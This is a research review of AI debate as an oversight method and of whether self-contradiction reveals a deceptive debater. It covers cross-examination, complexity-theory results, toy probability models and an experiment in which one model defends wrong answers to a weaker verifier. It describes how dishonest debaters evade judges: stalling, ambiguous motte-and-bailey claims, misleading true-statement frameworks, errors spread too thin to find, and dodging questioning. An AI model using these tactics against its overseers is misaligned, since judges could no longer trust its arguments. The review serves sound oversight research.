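# Self-contradiction as a sign of deception in AI debate

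## What a debate is and what counts as an inconsistency

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them reads the exchange and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a zero-sum training game in which each debater tries to win the judge's vote. They hoped that systems trained this way would settle on telling the truth, because an equally skilled opponent would expose any falsehood. Researchers count debate among the methods for scalable oversight, the problem of checking work that the checker could not have produced.

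One reason to expect debate to work is that the debater with the false answer may contradict itself. It has to defend a story that does not fit the facts, so under pressure it may say something incompatible with what it claimed in its opening speech two turns earlier. If the false side does this more often than the true side, self-contradiction gives the judge a cue, which is an observable feature that is more common in deceptive statements than in truthful ones, or that people believe is. A judge who cannot check any facts about the topic can still use this cue, because it only requires checking whether two statements can both be true.

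The idea that self-contradiction can be a sign of deception is far older than AI. Sporer and Masip (2023), in *Millennia of legal content criteria of lies and truths*, find it in Quintilian, the Roman teacher of rhetoric, who repeated the proverb that a liar should have a good memory. He meant it as advice to speakers who had to maintain a fiction.

Research on debate between machines is young by comparison, and much of it consists of proofs about idealised debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes a recent turn towards using debate to train models, and treats how to stop debaters from exploiting the judge as an open problem. Some papers also use "debate" to mean that several models discuss a question in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two procedures.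 Only the version with a judge requires someone to decide what a contradiction says about a debater's honesty.

### One question, asked two ways

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates about science fiction stories, mostly with people standing in for the AI systems. Only the debaters had read the story. Irving and colleagues had suggested this kind of information asymmetry as a workaround for experimenters who lack debaters smarter than the judge. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were verbatim. For everything else, the judge had to rely on what the debaters said.

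One story, "The Cool War", follows a Russian spy called Pashkov, and the question was why he sold small arms to a pair of Cuban agents. Debater A had the correct answer, that Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans. Debater B had to argue that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge started by giving each answer a 50% chance of being correct.

In the opening speeches, A quoted a passage about the Cubans' arrest in which they complain that a fat little Russian has framed them. B quoted Pashkov telling his customers, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States". The judge moved to 70% for B, partly from a mistaken belief that A's evidence had not mentioned arms. A pointed to the words that did, and the judge apologised and moved to 60% for A. A then presented the passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car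 for others to find. B never contested it, and the judge finished at 99% for the correct answer.

Michael and colleagues also put the question to a judge through consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, in which the judge questions a single expert. They assign the expert the wrong answer half the time, so the judge starts with the same odds as in a debate. They describe consultancy as a worst case of the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to earn high ratings. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound right.

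The consultant on "The Cool War" was assigned the wrong answer and, over eleven speeches, kept returning to the line about a disturbance near the United States. Asked what the other side would cite, the consultant mentioned the arrest, called it a tough sell, and never quoted the complaint about framing or the planting of the invoice. The judge assigned 60% to the wrong answer but remarked that evidence might be hidden.

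Michael and colleagues picked this question because its result was so clear-cut, so it can't show how often debate beats consultancy. It does suggest that the outcome may depend little on self-contradiction. Debater B and the consultant both told a false story about Pashkov's motive and kept to it, but B lost because of a quotation, while the consultant won by leaving one out.

### The claim, and how often it goes untested

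In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. The claim does not mention consistency, and a debater can refute a lie with a quotation, a calculation or a counterexample even if the liar never contradicts itself.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gives the stronger version. Its introduction motivates debate with the hope that competition favours the truth because "maintaining a consistent deceptive argument becomes more challenging than exposing falsehoods" and weak claims. In the experiment, people judged claims about COVID-19 after watching AI systems argue, and the researchers measured the judges' accuracy, confidence and changes of mind. Those measurements can show that debate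 helps a judge, but not that it helps because false cases contradict themselves.

Other papers make the same assumption. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) says one reason to use debate is that an exchange between agents "may expose logical inconsistencies". *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) builds the cue into the rules by warning debaters in the prompt that internal contradictions will severely damage their case. The warning might make the cue more useful, since the judge will act on it. It might also teach both debaters to avoid contradicting themselves, which would give the judge fewer contradictions to notice.

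Self-contradiction helps a judge only if both the debater with the false answer contradicts itself more often than its opponent does, and the judge notices the real contradictions without seeing too many that are not there.

### Incorrect is not the same as dishonest

Most experiments assign each debater an answer to defend. The correct debater is the one assigned the true answer and the incorrect debater the one assigned the false answer, whatever either believes. An honest debater asserts only what it believes, and a dishonest one asserts what it believes to be false or misleading. Papers on debate routinely ignore the difference between correct and honest, and use "the honest debater" for whichever debater has the answer marked as correct.

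Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that lying requires the speaker to believe the claim is false, and an assignment does not create that belief. They worry that a debater that sincerely believes the wrong answer could argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one. This matters for consistency because someone who misread the story is reporting one mistaken picture of events and does not have to keep an invented account separate from a remembered one. Carro and colleagues therefore asked their models what they believed before any debate began.

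The debater with the correct answer can also be the dishonest one. In a debate on the story "Stalemate in Space", the debater with the correct answer told the judge that an unnamed woman, not the heroine Evelyn, had shot Evelyn's father. Michael and colleagues report that this debater had decided to lie. The opponent attacked the claim, and the judge ended up 99% confident in the wrong answer.

Another of their sessions was about the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors in a story called "Rx". Debater A, the incorrect debater, admitted at once that neither of the two answers on offer was right, quoted the passage that gives the real specialties (medicine and surgery), and then argued for the assigned answer as a guess at what the question writer must have been thinking.

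In the original proposal, neither agent has to lie, since both choose their own answers and may even choose the same one. Experimenters who want a measurable result assign the sides instead, and some also relax the requirement to be honest for both debaters. A debater prompt in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) includes the instruction to remember that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". The debater assigned the true answer can receive this instruction too. Such an experiment therefore compares debaters arguing for correct answers with debaters arguing for incorrect ones, and any conclusion about honesty needs a further argument.

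### Five ways for statements to conflict

The simplest case is a contradiction within one speech. For example, a debater says that Pashkov had no plans of his own, then says three sentences later that the arms sale served his plans. The judge can notice this just by reading the speech carefully.

A contradiction across turns is harder to find, because the judge has to remember an earlier speech or scroll back to it. It is also harder to classify. In the session on the two doctors, Debater B opened by saying that the doctors have no specialties and split their tasks equally. Debater A quoted evidence against this, and B replied that this case was different, with the Red doctor doing more of the work because the Green doctor was afraid of killing the patient. Readers will disagree about whether that reply contradicts B's opening claim or qualifies it. The judge sided with B, whose answer the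 question writer had marked as correct.

Copies of a debater can also contradict each other. An experimenter can ask two copies of the same model the same question without letting either see the other's reply. Cross-examination, a proposed addition to debate, lets one debater question separated copies of its opponent and show the judge any conflicting answers. Sporer and Masip retell a biblical precedent in which two elders accuse Susanna of meeting a lover in her garden. Daniel questions them separately about which tree she stood under, and one names a mastic and the other a holm oak.

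Psychologists who study lying draw similar distinctions. Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016), in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, discuss consistency within a statement, between statements, and within a group whose members an interviewer questions separately. A group of suspects differs from a set of copies of a model because suspects can agree on a story beforehand. Vernham and colleagues note that liars who do so are often as consistent with one another as truth tellers are. Copies cannot agree on a story beforehand, but they share the same training and may invent the same detail.

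All of these count as self-contradiction, because in each case the same debater, or copies of it, makes two statements that cannot both be true. An evidence mismatch is a statement that conflicts with a source the judge can check, such as a highlighted quotation. A debater can be wrong about the source throughout the debate without contradicting itself, and catching the error requires access to the source or an opponent who will quote it. We can therefore use results about evidence mismatch to learn whether debaters can expose falsehoods, which is the other half of Rahman and colleagues' comparison, but not whether a false story is hard to keep consistent.

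Finally, a statement can conflict with the debater's own belief. This is dishonesty, but the transcript may not show it. An experimenter can look for it only by asking the model about the question outside the debate and comparing the answers.

### What should not go into the count

A debater in trouble can decline to answer. The consultant on "The Cool War" did something close to this, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives a formal example. Suppose a claim is true only if K separate facts all hold, and all of them do. The debater defending the claim must reveal all K facts to prove it, while the opponent only has to avoid revealing any. Evasion may well be a cue to deception, and two studies of repeated interviews, *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* and *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*,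 treat it separately from inconsistency. Counting the two together would attribute to contradiction some of the detection that is due to evasion. A misleading case also does not need false statements, since the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge reads it, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out.

Concession is a separate case. Michael and colleagues instruct their AI debaters that they may cede particular sub-claims and revise their arguments, but may never cede the assigned answer. A debater that grants a minor point has changed its position openly. A debater that admits or hints that its assigned answer is wrong has made a self-defeating argument. This can expose the wrong answer more thoroughly than any contradiction, but the debater has lost by telling the truth, so the loss is hardly evidence that lies are difficult to keep consistent.

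Honest correction is the hardest case to separate from contradiction, and the founding paper, by Irving and colleagues, treats it strictly. In its example, two agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule is unnatural in human discussion, where people learn as they talk, but they argue that training should end with agents who already use their best arguments, so a switch reveals a bad opening. They also suggest a variant with a fresh agent at every step, so that a later Alice has no motive to defend an earlier one's misstatement.

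Debaters who have not reached that ideal make mistakes, so Michael and colleagues softened the rule. They did not ask judges to penalise an exposed lie as heavily as possible, because a debater arguing for the correct answer may have misread the story.

Research on human memory suggests that contradictions are worth distinguishing from added or dropped details. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* summarises an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher, who asked people to recall the same event twice. Details that appeared only in the second account were accurate 87% of the time, those only in the first 93%, and those in both 95%. Contradictions were rare, and the contradictory details were accurate only 49% of the time. An account can therefore gain or lose details and remain mostly true, so a coder who marks every change as an inconsistency will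 find many in honest speakers.

### What the cue is worth to a judge

Let the incorrect debater contradict itself in a given debate with probability $p$, and the correct debater with probability $q$, independently of each other. The judge follows a crude rule: if exactly one debater slips, vote against that debater, and otherwise toss a coin. The vote is right whenever only the incorrect debater slips, and right half the time when both or neither do. The chance of a right vote is

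$$p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\right] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}.$$

Take $p = 0.30$ and $q = 0.10$. No experiment supplies these figures; they are inventions for illustration.

| Who contradicts itself | Share of debates | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the incorrect debater | 27% | 100% |
| Only the correct debater | 7% | 0% |
| Both | 3% | 50% |
| Neither | 63% | 50% |

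Exactly one debater contradicts itself in 34% of debates, and the vote is right in 79% of those (27 out of 34). A judge who remembers only these cases will overestimate the cue. The cue doesn't help in the other 66% of debates, and overall accuracy is 60%.

The formula depends on the difference between the two rates, not their ratio. If incorrect debaters contradict themselves in 3% of debates and correct ones in 1%, the judge is right only 51% of the time, even though the incorrect debater is three times as likely to slip. The formula also holds when the two debaters' slips are not independent. A confusing story might lead both debaters to contradict themselves in the same debate, which would change the 34% and the 79%, but the overall accuracy stays at $\tfrac{1}{2} + (p-q)/2$ because a debate in which both slip favours neither side.

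Real judges also make mistakes about contradictions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the judge notices 60% of the real ones and imagines one in 10% of speeches that have none, treating each debater's whole case as one speech. The judge then sees a contradiction in the incorrect debater's case 25% of the time ($0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.70 \times 0.10$) and in the correct debater's case 15% of the time. The gap has halved, and accuracy falls to 55%. In general, the gap is multiplied by the noticed share minus the imagined share, here 0.60 − 0.10. The judge in "The Cool War", for example, missed the word "arms" in a quotation and found fault with a speech that was in order.

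The coin toss is also a simplification, since a judge usually has other evidence. A judge who could use that evidence to be right more than 79% of the time in debates with a lone slip would be less accurate if they followed the rule instead.

The same calculation applies to consultancy. Suppose the judge trusts the consultant unless the judge catches a self-contradiction. Half the consultants are incorrect, and the judge catches a share $p$ of them; half are correct, and the judge believes a share $1-q$ of them. The average accuracy is again $\tfrac{1}{2} + (p-q)/2$, or 60% with the invented rates. A second debater therefore adds nothing to the value of the cue if the rates stay the same. For debate to do better through this cue, the opponent has to force more contradictions out of the false case or help the judge see those that occur. An opponent can also lead the judge to see contradictions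 that do not exist. In the session on the two doctors, each debater accused the other of self-contradiction, and B's charge was weak because A had only been explaining why a question writer might contrast blood with brain.

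## Why theory expects a false case to contradict itself

The theory of how an opponent can force contradictions out of a false case starts from an assumption by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They illustrate it with a counting problem. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to a very large number. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to count them all. Alice must also say how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, says which one, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After about thirty rounds, a range of a billion numbers has shrunk to a single number that the judge can test.

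If both of Alice's halves are correct, they won't add up to her false total, and the judge can see this by adding them. She therefore has to contradict herself or carry the error down to a claim that the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues describe the same pressure in a verbal game. Two players see a photograph that the judge can't see, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice says truthfully that the picture shows a cat and that a certain small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, can't admit that the green is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob now needs a third lie to protect the second. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult as long as the players knew how to play.

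Both examples assume that the liar sticks to earlier statements. If Alice could revise her prime counts after seeing which half Bob attacks, she could always move the error to the other half. Irving and colleagues measured the effect of this freedom in a simpler game without language. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. When the lying program had to name its false digit in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of games with six pixels. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, so that it could change its target during the game, the honest program won 74.4%. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. The rules of this game enforced the commitment without the judge having to notice a contradiction, but in a debate in words, someone has to hold the liar to their earlier statements.

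### Debaters who would not be pinned down

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how hard that was with human debaters. At OpenAI in the second half of 2019, they ran debates on short, confusing questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other knowingly defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The early free-text debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

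The dishonest debaters rarely had to contradict themselves, because they could avoid saying anything definite. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Barnes and colleagues interpret this as stalling and trying to take control of the conversation. Dishonest debaters also broke problems down misleadingly and then made claims that were individually true.

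To stop this, the team divided the debate into rounds. Each debater supported a claim with two to four short statements, 250 characters in all, and the opponent raised objections. The next round dealt with one disputed objection, and the judge decided the whole debate based on the last and narrowest round. Debaters could no longer drift from the disputed point, but the statements were ambiguous, and the dishonest side learned to exploit the ambiguity.

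Suppose the debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y is true. X has one meaning that is true but does not imply Y, and another that implies Y but is false. The debater can claim to have meant the first if the opponent attacks X, and the second if the opponent attacks the inference. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged. The two defences contradict each other, but the debater never has to give both. The judge can't simply punish ambiguity, because an honest debater with 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

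### Questioning a copy from before the attack

Barnes and colleagues' answer was cross-examination. Instead of making an argument, a debater may pick any earlier statement by the opponent and put a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of the opponent from just after it wrote that statement. The copy has no access to anything that came later, so it can't fit its answer to the attack. The questioner may ask a moderate number of times, for example ten, and show the judge only the answer that helps most.

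Such copies are easy to make with language models. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which formally defines the method, notes that an experimenter can run the same model several times or remove the earlier messages from what the model reads.

Now the honest debater can ask the copies what X means before deciding where to attack. If they consistently give the meaning that makes X true, the honest debater attacks the inference from X to Y. If they consistently give the meaning that implies Y, the honest debater attacks X. If they give both, the honest debater shows the judge the conflicting answers.

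Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with small numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To reach five, the debater needs three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The second count is right only if "between" includes 5, but then 5 is counted twice. If "between" excludes 5, the only prime in that range is 7.

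The honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using inequality signs, and the copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then objects that this range contains only one prime. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted both counts and objected to adding them.

The dishonest debater loses this debate without contradicting itself. The risk of being caught in a contradiction makes it commit to one meaning, and that commitment exposes the error. A skilled liar who expects cross-examination will do the same, so a judge might reach the right verdict in many such debates and hardly ever see a contradiction. If the theory is right, the number of visible contradictions could be a poor measure of how well cross-examination works.

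The floating iceberg is closer to a real argument. The dishonest debater says that when air escapes from a bubble in an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone, which does take up more room under the water once the air has gone, or the ice together with the air it held, whose total displacement does not change. The honest debater asks the copies whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air.

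If the copies mostly answer "only the ice", the honest debater accepts that this displacement increases and points out that water spills only if total displacement increases. If they mostly answer "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes rather than sinking. If they refuse to choose, Barnes and colleagues hope that rephrasing the question will either get an answer or produce a quotation that shows the judge that the debater is being evasive. They say cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but this is an impression from their own trial debates, not a measured success rate.

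### From PSPACE to NEXP

The formal argument uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. It replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues show that ideal debaters can lead such a judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, including the prime count. Ordinary debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE because, as Barnes and colleagues explain, a computer with enough memory for one transcript could search through every possible debate and work out the winner.

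NEXP is a larger class. It contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof may be exponentially long, which is too long for any judge to read.

To see why cross-examination helps, suppose a computation takes $2^n$ steps and its state, the contents of the machine's memory at a given moment, is too long for the judge to read. The dishonest debater claims a false final state. If states were short, the honest debater could use the halving method from the prime count: ask for the state at the midpoint, challenge whichever half contains an error, and repeat. Because they are long, the dishonest debater can only describe the midpoint vaguely.

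This does little harm in the first round, because the honest debater can work out two midpoint states, the one that follows from the true start and the one that would lead to the claimed end, then ask for a bit on which they differ. After another halving, the states at both ends of the disputed stretch may also be vague. Exponentially many versions of the new midpoint may fit some version of the earlier state, and exponentially many may fit some version of the later one, even though no version fits both. Whichever half the honest debater challenges, the dishonest debater can choose a version that makes that half look correct.

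Suppose the honest debater can question copies of its opponent made at the start of the game, asking for any bit of any state. Unless the copies split exactly evenly, more than half will give the same value, 0 or 1. The majority answers together describe a complete computation, and nothing later in the debate can change it. This computation starts in the right state and ends in the wrong one, so at least one of its steps must break the machine's rules. The honest debater can find such a step by repeatedly halving the computation, which takes about thirty rounds for a billion steps.

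The dishonest debater then has to state the few bits that the step involves. If it gives the same values as its copies, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If it changes one, the honest debater asks the copies for that bit several times and shows the judge an answer that conflicts with the new value. The dishonest debater can either contradict itself or say something the judge can check and find false. Alice had the same choice with the primes, but now the method also works for a story too long for the judge to read.

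*Weak HCH accesses EXP* ranks proposals for training AI by the hardest problems they could solve in theory. It puts debate at PSPACE and debate with cross-examination at NEXP. These rankings depend on ideal players. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* notes that debate reaches a smaller class when optimal play is not assumed, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls the original assumption of debaters with unlimited computing power too strong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proves the more modest result that debaters with limited computing power can use cross-examination to settle any problem solvable in polynomial time. The judge's work grows only with the logarithm of the length of the computation, and the number of human judgments stays constant.

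Some later papers use "cross-examination" for a different procedure. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), one debater carries out a whole computation and the other either accepts it or points to a wrong step. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, one debater states the probability of each next bit and the other accepts or challenges it. Neither procedure depends on copies of a debater disagreeing, so these results do not support the idea that liars contradict themselves. The prover-estimator design drops counterarguments. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists bringing back both counterarguments and cross-examination as an open problem.

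### What the argument takes for granted

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. A debater therefore loses if the judge sees compelling evidence that it has lied or misled, and the judge can accept anything both debaters agree on. Barnes and colleagues argue that looking for evidence of one lie is much easier than weighing the overall strength of both cases.

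The assumption may be false, since both debaters might lie. Barnes and colleagues reply that it only has to produce the right incentives. If the judge prefers honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, whatever the judge does when both sides lie. The reply holds for debaters who never make mistakes, but an honest debater who does make them can lose the whole debate over a slip that looks like a lie. Michael and colleagues softened the rule for this reason.

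Even if honesty is the best strategy, training still has to find it. Barnes and colleagues worry that it might never do so, because a judge who reliably rewards only complete honesty gives a model no reason to lie a little less. A commenter on their post was more hopeful, arguing that when two dishonest debaters meet, the one who lies more blatantly will usually be caught first and lose, which rewards the other for lying less. The commenter added that much depends on the judge, because a debater who can't defend a point will start to argue that it is irrelevant.

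The Turing-machine argument also requires the honest debater to know how the other side's copies would answer, or at least how often they would give each answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by making the two debaters copies of each other. Another commenter doubted that this was enough, because two copies of one person racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and know little about the other's. In reply, someone proposed sharing the model's activations, the internal values it computes while working, so that one model in effect argues both sides. Irving and colleagues had suggested something similar, and thought it would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Even then, a debater might use a long argument whose flaw neither side can find. Barnes and Christiano later discussed this problem, known as obfuscated arguments,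 in *Debate update*.

### Ways around the questions

The most obvious way to avoid a contradiction is to give a non-committal answer. When asked whether C is true, a copy can say that the claim is badly framed and neither true nor false. Barnes and colleagues reply that a debater who says this can no longer use C, because the opponent will quote the answer. An argument for a false conclusion needs some specific premises, and the debater must commit to them. They concede that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency may still defeat the method.

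People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues also designed substitutes. In one, each side has two players, and B's partner leaves the room while B debates. If A suspects that B has shaped an answer to suit the later debate, B's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. A's partner then sees both answers and guesses which one came from B's partner. If the guess is correct, A's team wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this game, and comments on it raised several more problems. One commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team that expects to lose should challenge an answer whether or not it suspects anything.

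A different commenter agreed that this flaw was fatal and suggested using yes-or-no questions instead, with A winning outright if B and B's partner disagree. This removes the guess, but the commenter recognised that A could then ask something so abstruse that two honest partners would probably answer it differently, such as an elaborate version of the question about a tree falling in an empty forest. The contradiction would be real but wouldn't be evidence about honesty. Someone defended the original design, in which a person compares the answers, by replying that "dog" and "canine" should count as the same answer wherever the difference is irrelevant. That helps with wording, but honest partners may still disagree about the substance of an abstruse question.

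Two dishonest partners could also avoid contradicting each other by agreeing to answer "yes" to everything. One suggested remedy is to reverse the question at random, so that one partner is asked whether the animal is a dog and the other whether it is not a dog. This restricts A to questions that are easy to reverse. A participant also noted that A can use the answers as evidence, and can therefore phrase a question so that "yes" damages B's case.

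Barnes and colleagues themselves raise a deeper difficulty. The game may have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing its own. A dishonest debater does best if its copies agree with one another but its opponent, which is also a copy, cannot predict them. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies, partners lose unless they choose the same move, and no team can coordinate in secret. If partners settle on a move by reasoning, the other team can follow the same reasoning and beat it. If they choose at random, they match only a third of the time. Barnes and colleagues expect that this could make training unstable. A liar's copies might contradict each other often at one stage of training and rarely at another, in which case the rate measured at one stage would be a poor guide to the rate at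 the next.

### The cost of asking again

Repeated questions catch a wavering liar quickly. If a copy gives a damaging answer with probability $d$ each time, and the answers are independent, then $k$ questions produce at least one damaging answer with probability

$$1-(1-d)^k.$$

Five questions have a 97% chance of exposing a dishonest copy that gives the damaging answer half the time. But by the same formula, an honest copy that makes an error in 5% of its answers has a 23% chance of making at least one error in five questions.

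The table uses these two invented error rates and the crude rule from the previous section, under which the judge votes against a debater if only that debater slips, and otherwise tosses a coin.

| Questions to each side | Dishonest side exposed | Honest side slips | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 10% | 83% |
| 4 | 94% | 19% | 88% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% | 87% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 80% |
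| 20 | over 99.9% | 64% | 68% |

Accuracy peaks at four questions. By then the liar has almost no chance of escaping, so each extra question mostly catches honest debaters. Ten questions, the number Barnes and colleagues give as an example, is too many for this judge. A better-prepared liar lowers accuracy more than extra questions do. If its copies give the damaging answer only 10% of the time, the judge can't get above about 63%, however many questions it asks.

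Much of the damage comes from letting the questioner choose which answer to show. A judge who sees one bad answer does not know whether it was one of two answers or one of twenty. A judge who saw all ten answers could easily tell five bad ones from one, but reading them would use up some of the time cross-examination was meant to save.

### Questioning a single model

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) finds the same tension when a person questions one language model with no opposing debater, as in consultancy. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions and checks the answers. In this paper, the verifier is a person who may get a check wrong.

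The running example is a conference schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. A speaker called Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. The two overlap, which contradicts the model's own claim. The organiser makes a complete list of requirements before the conversation starts, draws one at random in each round, and checks it against fixed records. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails.

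Let $q$ be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check when the organiser does it correctly, and let $c$ be a lower limit on the chance that the organiser does so. A false claim then passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1-c(1-q).$$

A running score starts at 1, and every pass multiplies it by $1/\bar q$. The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the risk they will tolerate of accepting a false claim. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most $\delta$, however the model adapts its answers. If the score can reach the threshold in time, the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the probabilities that the model answers adequately and that the organiser checks the answer correctly.

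Longer questioning therefore protects against false claims but gives true ones more chances to fail. In one case that Zhang and colleagues work through, any review of two to eleven checks meets both error targets, and a longer one misses the target for true claims. Other cases have no workable length. If a schedule has 100 requirements and violates only one, a random check finds the conflict 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organiser who checks correctly 90% of the time and tolerates a 5% risk would need more than 300 passed checks to accept the schedule, far beyond a limit of 20.

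The guarantee requires that the claim have a definite truth value that stays fixed during the review, and that the limits on error hold whatever the model has said so far. Ordinary questions about a story do not meet the second condition. A model that has prepared one consistent false account can pass every consistency test, so $q$ is 1, each pass multiplies the score by 1, and the questioner learns nothing however many consistent answers the model gives. In the schedule example, the organiser avoids this problem by drawing from a list that includes every possible conflict.

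Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with a second model as the verifier, though it used neither their prescribed checks nor their threshold. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of runs. This rose to 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that its defence should stay convincing, but the difference could easily be chance. Haiku may have rejected the other answers because it recognised them as wrong, so the result doesn't show that the defences were inconsistent.

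The same pair also answered questions without any instruction to deceive. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's false initial answers and 67% of its true ones without a change of answer. If half the answers had been false, and every other outcome counted as a rejection, Haiku would have been right 76% of the time. On 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the false answers and 25% of the true ones. The same calculation gives 46%, slightly worse than chance.

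## Why theory also allows false cases with no visible contradiction

The argument for cross-examination assumes that a false case contains a false statement and that somebody can lead the judge to it. But some false cases contain only true statements, and others contain a false statement that neither debater can find.

### True claims in a misleading framework

The OpenAI team that devised cross-examination often saw dishonest debaters break a problem down in the wrong way and then fill in the pieces with true claims. The team's question about a floating ice cube with a large air bubble can illustrate this. The water level stays the same when the cube melts, because the cube displaces its own weight of water and then turns into that weight of water. A debater who has to argue that the level falls could make four true claims that suggest this false conclusion: part of the bubble lies below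 the waterline, it takes up room there, the air escapes as the ice melts, and escaped air takes up no room in the water.

True statements can't contradict one another, so a judge looking for self-contradiction will find none in this case. The team's own rules made the problem worse by narrowing each debate to a single disputed claim. As Barnes and Christiano point out, the honest debater then has to pick one claim to dispute when the fault lies in what the claims jointly imply. Their remedy was to add a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can now dispute the step from the four claims to the conclusion, and the dishonest debater has to defend that step in words.

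Misleading frameworks therefore weaken the claim that liars contradict themselves, at least while the rules let a debater leave its conclusion implied. They also give an advantage to the debater who sets the framework. The team found that the honest debater did worse when it could only attack its opponent's framework than when it presented its own, so they had both debaters make their opening arguments at the same time.

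### An error spread too thin to find

In the prime-counting game, Bob could always say which of Alice's two counts was wrong. The OpenAI team also considered debaters who can't do this. Suppose the debaters can count primes exactly over short ranges, but for long ranges have only a rule of thumb whose errors average out to zero. They also both happen to know the true total for one long range.

Suppose the true total is 6,000 and the dishonest debater claims 6,016. It must also give a count for each half, and its rule of thumb gives estimates of 3,010 and 2,980. These add up to 5,990, 26 short of the claim, so it adds 13 to each and announces 3,023 and 2,993, which add up to the false total. The two counts are too high by 8 on average, but the rule of thumb is too rough for the honest debater to tell which half contains more of the error, or whether one of the counts is correct. The honest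 debater therefore has to pick a half at random, and the dishonest debater splits that half in the same way.

If the total is $k$ too high, the average error left after $m$ random halvings is

$$\frac{k}{2^m}.$$

Six halvings divide the range into 64 pieces. If the dishonest debater's count contains 16 errors, all in the same direction, at most 16 of those pieces can be wrong. The honest debater therefore reaches a correct piece at least 75% of the time, and the judge, who checks only that piece, finds nothing wrong with the count. After ten halvings, the chance of reaching a wrong piece is below 2%.

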